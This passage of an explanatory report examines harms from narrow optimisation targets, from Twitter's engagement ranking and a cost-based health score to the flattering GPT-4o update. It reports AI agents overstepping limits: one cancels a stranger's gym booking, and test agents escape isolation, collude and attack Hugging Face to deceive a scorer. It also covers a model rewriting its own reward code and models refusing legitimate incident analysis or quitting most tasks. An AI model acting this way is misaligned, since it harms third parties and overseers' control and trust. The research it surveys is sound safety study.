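Turner argued that training need not produce a system that seeks reward, which leaves open that it sometimes will. The models in *School of Reward Hacks* tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000. This behaviour was rare and followed training that encouraged cheating, but it is hard to call a habit, because the model had never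 been rewarded for rewriting the code.

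## AI systems in use: feeds, chatbots, scoring tools and agents

Companies rarely publish the objective functions of the AI systems they sell or let outsiders compare two versions that differ only in their target. To judge whether a target caused a particular harm, outsiders have to rely on audits, company statements and, occasionally, the records an AI system leaves behind.

How a harm could have been prevented depends on its source. A *wrong target* does harm even when the system works as its makers intended, so only a different target would help. A *missing limit* lets a system pursue a reasonable target by methods people would have forbidden if they had thought of them. In a *faulty set-up*, the people running the system gave it an impossible task, false information or access it should not have had. The incomplete-target explanation covers wrong targets and many missing limits, since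 the methods people would have forbidden often harm something the score omits, but it doesn't cover faulty set-ups.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Social media companies earn advertising money by keeping people on their sites. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this goal is too general to determine which post a particular person should see next. Companies therefore rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, liking, replying or watching a video. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement into one score. The score was still an incomplete target because it gave little weight to what people would say they wanted to see.

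In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this ranking on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

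| Outcome | Engagement feed relative to chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger that tweets expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, whichever side the author opposed | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
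| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

An effect of 0.24 is modest. If the answers followed a normal distribution, a random tweet from the engagement feed would score higher than one from the chronological feed about 57 per cent of the time. The last row matters most for the argument about side effects. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so the ranking achieved its aim, but it chose political tweets that people said they wanted less.

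Each participant supplied both feeds, so differences between people cannot explain the result. But the ranking could also draw on accounts the person did not follow, and some of the difference may come from that wider choice of tweets.

Milli and colleagues also tested a feed with a different target. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. As in Campbell's example of the employment office, changing the measure replaced one problem with another. However, a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed.

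The audit does not show that the ranking changed anyone's politics for long. It measured reactions to individual tweets, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Andrew Guess and others, which lasted up to three months and found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. But the audit may understate the harm because it compared the two feeds at one moment. If users have learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewards such tweets, the chronological feed is angrier too.

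In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Those accounts tended to share the person's values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted leaned slightly the other way (−0.15). The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

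People generally liked and reposted what agreed with their values, but they also replied to posts they wanted to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total if every other action counted the same as a like. The explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. Their data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies.

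### Division without an engagement target

Some of the division on social media may arise no matter how a company ranks posts. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a small artificial platform whose users were 500 copies of a language model, usually GPT-4o mini. Each played a person whose age, party, religion and other details came from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow somebody.

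The users sorted themselves by party, with about 92 per cent of follows staying within a group. The study's index, which is the share of follows that cross political lines minus the share that do not, averaged −0.84. Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient for followers was 0.83, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers.

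In Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, half of each user's feed came from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts. This is a simple form of engagement ranking, so their statement that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement is not quite true of that platform. A better test is the variant that showed strangers' newest posts first. In that variant, the Gini coefficient for followers fell to 0.51, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of about 200. But the division between parties did not shrink, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

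In this model, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality in attention but not the division. Even a coefficient of 0.51 leaves attention quite unequal, which fits the explanation that inequality can arise without a target, as wealth inequality did in the yard-sale model.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that the same mechanism divides real users. The mechanism here is that people repost what stirs them, reposts introduce users to new accounts, and the accounts they follow determine what they see next. Language models learn from text by and about real people, some of it written on platforms that rank by engagement, so the simulated Democrats may have avoided simulated Republicans because the model had already learned that pattern. Hiding users' biographies made little difference, and two other models gave similar results, but those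 models learned from similar text.

Researchers can check simulations against people, at least on narrower questions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes Meta researchers, simulated 13,835 users and added verified news to their feeds. Engagement with news rose, as it had in a comparable study of human users, and the effect for a given amount of added news was similar. This is some reason to trust simulated reactions to posts, but it is weaker evidence about whether simulated users form realistic networks, because the experiment lasted only 20 steps and measured interest in news.

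The audit is compatible with Larooij and Törnberg's simulation because they address different stages. The audit took people's networks as given and compared what two feeds showed them, while the simulation modelled how networks form. An engagement target can make a divided network angrier even if the network would have divided without that target.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as regular contact with a nurse and appointments at short notice. Places are limited, so many health systems use software to give each patient a risk score and offer help to those with the highest scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used product whose score predicts what a patient's care will cost. According to slides about the study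 from SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer, this software covers 70 million patients a year.

Cost is an imperfect proxy for illness because it depends on how much care people receive as well as how much they need. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of treatment a year. The first lives near a clinic, can take time off work, and receives all of it. The second has neither advantage and receives $7,000 worth. Software that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient alongside people who need only $7,000 of treatment, so the second patient can miss out on extra help despite already getting too little care.

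This happened to Black patients across the programme. Health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers calculated the 46.5 per cent figure by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

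Stricter selection increases the effect of this kind of error. Two equally sick groups might have costs that follow normal distributions with the same spread, but with the second group's average 0.3 standard deviations lower because of poor access. A cut-off that admits half of the first group admits 38 per cent of the second. A cut-off that admits 3 per cent of the first group admits about 1.5 per cent of the second. The second group's chance of admission therefore falls from about three-quarters of the first group's to half, though the error in the measure has not changed.

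The harm is easier to trace to the target here than in any other case in this section. The software already predicted costs accurately, so better prediction would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own scores on the same patients. Black patients made up about 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the score predicted total cost, and about 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Each score had a single target, so the improvement came from choosing a better target rather than adding a second. This strongly supports the incomplete-target explanation. The harm did not require the health systems to intend discrimination, and the software did not use race as an input.

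After the study, the researchers worked with the software's manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent. In 2024 the US government issued a rule barring health-care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools. Someone would still have to repeat the audit with recent records to find out which patients hospitals now select.

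### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbots can develop unwanted behaviour even when developers ask users directly what they like instead of guessing from clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The result was *sycophancy*, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements.

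OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The company thinks the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher overall as long as the ratings carry less than a third of the total weight. If their weight rises above a third, training favours flattery, even if both signals still give the same scores.

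This case doesn't fit the single-target explanation well, because the trouble came when OpenAI added a measure. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but it is weak evidence of whether acting on the answer helped them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The same weakness affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. User approval is a poor check on a model that training has pushed towards being liked, because the check misses the same problems as the training. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release on qualitative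 grounds.

It is uncertain how much of the change came from the ratings. The update also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that retrained the model without the ratings. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before this update, so the ratings probably amplified an existing tendency rather than created it.

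### A stranger's gym booking

AI agents act through other people's software, so they can do more than give bad answers. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes an AI personal assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The gym's website displayed restrictions that its booking software did not enforce, and the agent booked further ahead than customers were supposed to. When the user asked it to move them up a waiting list, it cancelled somebody else's reservation.

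The user's target was reasonable. A human assistant could have phoned the gym to ask about moving up the waiting list. The problem was that nothing stopped the agent from changing other people's bookings. The user had not forbidden it, presumably because they had not thought the agent could do it, and the software allowed it. If the gym had checked whose booking it was before cancelling it, the agent could not have done this harm, even with the same instruction.

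A waiting list also links the target directly to what it omits. One customer can move up only if another leaves or loses a place, so any quick way to succeed is likely to harm a stranger. The loss in this case was an externality in the strict sense. Zhu reports the case as a short anecdote, without naming the agent or explaining how its developer had trained it, so it shows that such harm can happen but not how often.

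CSIRO's article also gives an example of a faulty set-up. Anthropic told agents in a cybersecurity test that they were inside a simulation, but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One model noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and went on attacking. Correct information or a properly closed environment would probably have prevented the damage without any change to the target. But the model continued despite those signs, so the set-up may not fully explain what happened.

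### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used a set of problems called ExploitGym and gave each agent its own task in a supposedly isolated environment. Over several days, a large group of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face concluded the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested links to such tests.

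*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of what the agents were trying to do. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

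Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning as well as see their actions, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already found a forbidden way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to inspect their records and disqualify them, so they looked for information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer. Hugging Face's investigators, judging from the actions they could see, thought the agents were trying to steal the answers, and CSIRO's article gives the same explanation.

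The agents attacked another company to get round a check of the records, but OpenAI's scorer did not inspect the records. The agents could have achieved perfect marks by submitting the answers they already had.

This finding is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its behaviour. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

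Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two colleagues later examined how the test awarded marks. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on *Fortune* magazine, they found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the attack. Under this scoring, an agent that maximised only its expected mark would cheat whenever it had any chance of success. If one attempt in ten went undetected, an extra penalty for being caught, equal to just over a ninth of the value of a pass, would remove the advantage of cheating.

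But scoring agents in a test does not by itself train them. The behaviour must have come from earlier training, from the instructions or from what happened during the test, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training. Some of the behaviour also does not look like the pursuit of a score. Agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to work together might explain this.

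Unlike the booking agent, which lacked a rule, these agents had rules that nobody enforced effectively. The instructions limited them to one specified weakness in the target program and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it disabled certain safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do, and that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The next section discusses whether more rules would have helped.

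The set-up was also faulty. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

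Nobody has published an experiment that changes only one of these factors. OpenAI could repeat the test in a secure environment with only solvable tasks, and separately with credit for admitting that a task is impossible. The set-up would be mostly to blame if the first change stopped the cheating, and the scoring would be if the second did. If some agents still broke rules for one another's benefit in both versions, that would point to their training.

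OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Stronger isolation would contain such behaviour without changing what the models try to do.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and 80 losses of control would not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security,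 and used an outside chatbot. If so, the impossible tasks in ExploitGym cannot explain all of these escapes.

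## Tests of the alternatives: more goals, limits, rules and correction

If a narrow target causes harm, changing the target or how hard a system pursues it should reduce that harm. Researchers have tested several such changes on AI systems, mostly in simulations. Governments have tried similar changes in economies and ecosystems, but usually without a comparison case.

### One score or several

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They accept that an agent may have many goals, but think one number can represent a weighted combination of them. They illustrate the idea with an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and even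 build a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that this agent closely resembles the machine in a well-known AI safety thought experiment, which is told to make paperclips and consumes every available resource. They also point out that maximising a weighted sum of goals can never reach some good compromises.

Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals. If the first goal has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the plans are worth 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Whatever *w* is, one of the first two plans is worth at least 5, so (4, 4) never ranks first. Requiring at least 3 on each goal leaves only (4, 4), because the other two plans each score zero on one goal. A minimum set too high, such as 5 on each goal, would rule out all three plans.

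The example counts against weighted sums, but not against single scores in general. If a plan's value is the sum of the square roots of its two scores, (4, 4) is worth 4 and each of the others about 3.16. A single score can reproduce any consistent ranking of a finite list of plans.

A reward that an agent earns step by step is more restrictive. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no reward works if it depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a caretaker robot should either shut both doors of a building or leave both open, and nothing at the second door records what it did at the first. If both acceptable plans earn the highest possible total, shutting only one door must earn that total too, because the two mixed plans pair the same four rewards differently and neither can exceed the maximum. A reward that also depended on the robot's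 earlier actions could avoid this.

The practical argument for separate goals is stronger than the mathematical one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that designers would find several goals easier to specify than one score that captures them all. People could then see which trade-off a system had made and change it without retraining from the beginning. However, their paper includes no experiment showing that such systems cause fewer side effects.

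### Weights and floors in a robot

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system with two goals. An AI model proposed several movements for a simulated robot arm. A checking program predicted the result of each movement and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The arm then made the highest-scoring movement. The researchers put errors into the checker, such as making it misjudge the positions of objects, and ran 60 tasks ten times each.

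With an accurate checker, choosing from 75 movements instead of taking the first one raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent and cut the share of runs that broke a safety constraint from 10.3 to 4.5 per cent. With faulty checkers, 47.0 per cent of tasks were completed safely and 9.1 per cent of runs broke a constraint, so choosing from more movements still helped a little on average. It did harm in some tasks, such as one where the arm had to put a banana in its place. Violations there rose from 40 to 80 per cent as the number of movements went from 5 to 50, though the researchers chose this task because it showed the effect clearly.

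In one group of tasks involving human safety, changing the weights to suit each kind of error raised the number of safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. But across the 57 tasks not used to choose the weights, the gain was less than two percentage points, and with a different error the new weights made both safety and completion worse.

Another test used an absolute floor, in which the system discarded every movement that the checker predicted to be unsafe. This stops the arm from accepting a known danger for the sake of progress, but it doesn't help when the checker misses a danger. In one set of recorded decisions, the number of times this method chose an unsafe movement that looked safe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a wider search includes more movements that the checker wrongly rates as safe.

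Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising when people disagree or lack information, unless too many people push against the boundaries. The robot experiment supports this exception, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a gap in the boundary.

### Floors and ceilings for societies

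The British economist Kate Raworth proposed *doughnut economics* in 2012. The inner edge of the doughnut is a social floor, which includes enough food, health care and education for everyone. The outer edge is an ecological ceiling based on the *planetary boundaries* that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. These are nine limits on pressures such as climate change and nitrogen pollution. A government that follows this approach cannot make up for hunger with a higher average income.

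There is little evidence that adopting the doughnut changes outcomes. Amsterdam adopted it in 2020, and other cities have used it. *A multi-objective optimization framework for sustainable transitions* (Hasan, Cao Pinna and colleagues, 2026) describes recent city studies as using the doughnut to set out aspirations. Daniel O'Neill and colleagues found in 2018 that none of about 150 countries met its people's basic needs while staying within its share of the planet's limits. Their finding shows how hard the goal is to reach, but it doesn't test a policy for reaching it.

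Hasan and colleagues built a model in which 100 policies affect 30 social and environmental targets. Larger budgets improved the results, with diminishing returns. The links between policies and targets were random, so the model cannot show how a real city would perform. The researchers also measured overall success with a weighted sum, so a gain on one target can compensate for a failure on another, which a floor is meant to prevent.

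The evidence for legally enforced ceilings is better. The European Union limits total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and requires companies to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside this scheme with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, with no detectable fall in economic activity. The scheme caps one measured quantity, as did the catch limits that helped American fish stocks recover, so these results support enforceable limits more than they support the doughnut as a whole.

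### Pursuing the target less hard

Another remedy is to keep an imperfect target but limit how hard the system optimises it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when training should stop. They represent the proxy and the true goal as arrows, and the designer supplies *θ*, the largest angle that could lie between them. If *θ* is 30°, any change in behaviour within 60° of the proxy's arrow is within 90° of every possible true goal, so it cannot worsen performance on any of them, but a change beyond 60° might. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin *θ* times its greatest possible value, which is half of that value in this example.

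Researchers ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds with randomly generated goals. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the tests, and early stopping prevented all of these falls. It also cut short many runs that would have kept improving, and lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of world. If the designer underestimates *θ*, the guarantee no longer holds.

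In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation*, which limits the choice of action. A quantiliser ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by score and picks one at random from the best fraction, *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it discards nine-tenths of the ordinary actions, so each of the rest becomes ten times as likely. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, on any measure of harm that is never negative. If one ordinary action in 10,000 causes a disaster, at most one quantilised action in 1,000 will. This bound holds even when nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

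A quantiliser's safety guarantee becomes much weaker over a long task. If an agent makes ten successive choices with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. *Embedded Agency* adds that lowering *q* appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning, and that a quantiliser has no particular reason to build other systems that quantilise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) argues that many kinds of decision-maker, including quantilisers as well as perfect maximisers, tend to seek power under most goals.

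*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an early test in which an agent moved around a grid with one square that reported a false high reward. A standard learning agent tended to exploit that square. A quantilising agent chose at random among squares with high reported rewards, so it spent more time on good ones. It earned a much higher true reward than the standard agent, although their reported rewards were similar.

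Khattar and colleagues tested a related method, *soft selection*, on their robot. Movements with higher scores were more likely to be chosen, but the top-scoring one was not always chosen. The table shows the results with 75 candidates, at the setting the researchers highlighted for each error.

| Error in the checker | Safe completion: top score → soft selection | Violations: top score → soft selection |
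|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Random error in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The gains are modest, and some may be due to chance, since each figure comes from 600 runs and the researchers tried four settings. In the first two rows, soft selection with a faulty checker completed more tasks safely than taking the top score with an accurate checker. This may be because the accurate checker looks only five control steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task.

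Similar methods work on text. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hedging between high-scoring answers significantly outperformed always taking the top-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of unusual answers. A second network learns to predict how the reward model responds to typical answers, so a poor prediction suggests that an answer is unusual. With this method, accuracy on school mathematics problems kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell. The method would help less where the best answer is unusual.

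### Penalties for side effects

A system can also pay a penalty for changing things outside its task. The difficulty is to define such a change without listing everything people value. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner and colleagues developed, does this by giving the agent a set of extra goals and measuring how each action affects its ability to achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

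score = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀).

*R* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *Qᵢ* is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* afterwards. The baseline action, *a*₀, is usually to do nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot earns 9 points by taking a short route that pushes a box permanently into a corner, and 7 by going round the box. The extra goals are to have the box by the door and by the window, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner reduces both to zero, so the total change is 20 out of 20 and the penalty is *λ* × 20/20, or *λ*. The robot still takes the short route if *λ* is 1, because 9 − 1 is more than 7, but it goes round if *λ* is 3.

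In 2020, Turner and colleagues found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a fairly complex simulated game, with a modest drop in task performance. A random goal can work because an action that destroys options usually affects many goals at once. But if none of the extra goals depends on the thing at risk, the agent receives no penalty for damaging it. The formula also penalises improvements, and it does not specify how to choose *λ*.

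Overman and Bayati set *λ* by adjusting it after every action. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. If the acceptable rate of harm is 5 per cent, one harmful action raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it. The long-run rate of harm therefore cannot stay above 5 per cent, provided a strong enough penalty makes the agent fall back on a safe action. In tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced unethical acts while preserving the reward. In both cases, the rates of harm closely matched the targets.

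The guarantee covers how often harm occurs, not how bad it is, and someone has to recognise each harm after it happens. The method also weakens the penalty after every safe action, so the penalty can be low just before a serious mistake if a long safe period came first.

### Written rules and trained judgement

Developers can also forbid an action regardless of how well it would score. Anthropic compares such rules with trained judgement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, but they cannot cover every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm in unforeseen cases. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on judgement but absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to make biological weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

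Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared broad and detailed principles in 2023. They trained chatbots using a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models learned to stop expressing a desire for power, though the principle didn't mention it. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. The study supports combining the two, but it mostly measured chatbots' statements rather than the actions of agents.

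In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, took a combined approach, training models to read written principles against secretly breaking rules and to reason about how the principles applied. In tests, covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and this awareness reduced the misbehaviour, so its conduct outside tests may be worse. This is one reason judgement is harder to verify than obedience to a simple rule.

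Even a simple rule needs judgement to apply. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 AI models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, with instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. In 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks, the models changed something without asking, for example by forwarding one of two emails that both fitted the description. Across all tasks, 15.2 per cent of runs included a change the user had not authorised. The rate was about twice as high when the task involved linked records, such as a series of meetings, as when it involved isolated ones. The general argument predicts this, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

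These changes are easy to miss because the task often succeeds. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same problem in coding agents *harmful success*. An agent may finish its task but delete unrelated files along the way, and the user may not think to check.

In a smaller study with three of the models, a stricter rule requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that loss might disappear in real use, since the benchmark does not simulate a full conversation in which the user answers. Showing a preview of each change reduced task completion less, but clearly helped only one model.

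Telling agents when to quit can also make them safer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), instructions on when to quit more than doubled Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score, and most models lost little helpfulness. However, Claude quit 72 per cent of the tasks, so the instructions would reduce helpfulness much more in ordinary work, where few tasks are dangerous enough to abandon.

Rules can have side effects too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack. CSIRO recounts that the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Zhu suggests having another AI system or a person inspect an agent's plan before it acts. Nobody can list every harmful route in advance, but anyone who reads a plan to cancel a stranger's gym booking can see what is wrong with it. Because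 the inspector can make mistakes, he would combine inspection with other safeguards, including reversible actions.

### Correcting the target

*Adaptive management*, which Holling and the ecologist Carl Walters developed in the 1970s, assumes that managers will get some things wrong. Managers state what they expect a policy to do, monitor the result, and revise both the policy and their model of the ecosystem.

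The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting rules this way since 1995. For mallards, it began with four models that disagreed about how hunting and crowding affect the population. Each model predicted the next year's population, and the service gave more weight to the models whose predictions came closest to the annual survey. It then chose the rules expected to produce the largest long-term harvest, giving less value to harvests expected to leave the population below a set size. The target was still mainly the number of ducks shot, but managers could correct mistaken beliefs about the population sooner. The effect on the ducks is hard to measure because nobody managed a similar population the old way for comparison.

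Valuable fish declined in a fishery off north-western Australia as trawling grew, and scientists disagreed about whether the nets were also destroying the seabed habitat. In the 1980s, managers closed some areas to trawlers and left others open. The fish recovered in the closed areas, which supported the habitat explanation.

Such experiments are rare. Walters reported in 1997 that only seven of the 25 attempts at adaptive management he had taken part in led to a large experiment, and that only two of those seven were well designed. Experiments cost money and may require managers to close a profitable fishery before they know that closure is necessary.

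AI developers can run this kind of comparison more cheaply. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games using a reward model that learned from people's judgements of short clips. When the reward model's training ended before the agent's, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. New judgements throughout training corrected this unanticipated fault, and the agent learned to play properly.

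Vamplew and colleagues propose a similar cycle for systems already in use. The system works out a good plan for each possible balance between its goals. People choose a balance, review the results, and can then change the balance or add a goal. This resembles the theorem on updating proxies, which requires a robot to move slowly enough between reviews. Vamplew and colleagues have not tested the full cycle, and they acknowledge that a very capable system might deceive its reviewers.

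Correction works only if people notice the harm while they can still undo it. OpenAI's staff noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within two days and could restore the old model, but they could not undo any harm from advice that users had already followed. In German forestry, clear evidence of the harm took a century to appear. No later correction could bring back a wild salmon stock that had died out.

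### What the changes cost

According to the blog post *On Efficiency*, adding a constraint worsens results on the original target, and the harder the problem becomes, the worse the factors left out of it tend to fare. In the three-plan example, the floor that protects both goals lowers the score on the favoured one from 10 to 4.

This reasoning assumes that the system was already achieving as much as it could, which often isn't true. In the office tests, GPT-5.4 completed 88.1 per cent of tasks and made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs. DeepSeek V3.2 made such changes in 23.9 per cent of runs without completing more tasks (87.6 per cent). The French manufacturers also cut emissions without a detectable loss of business.

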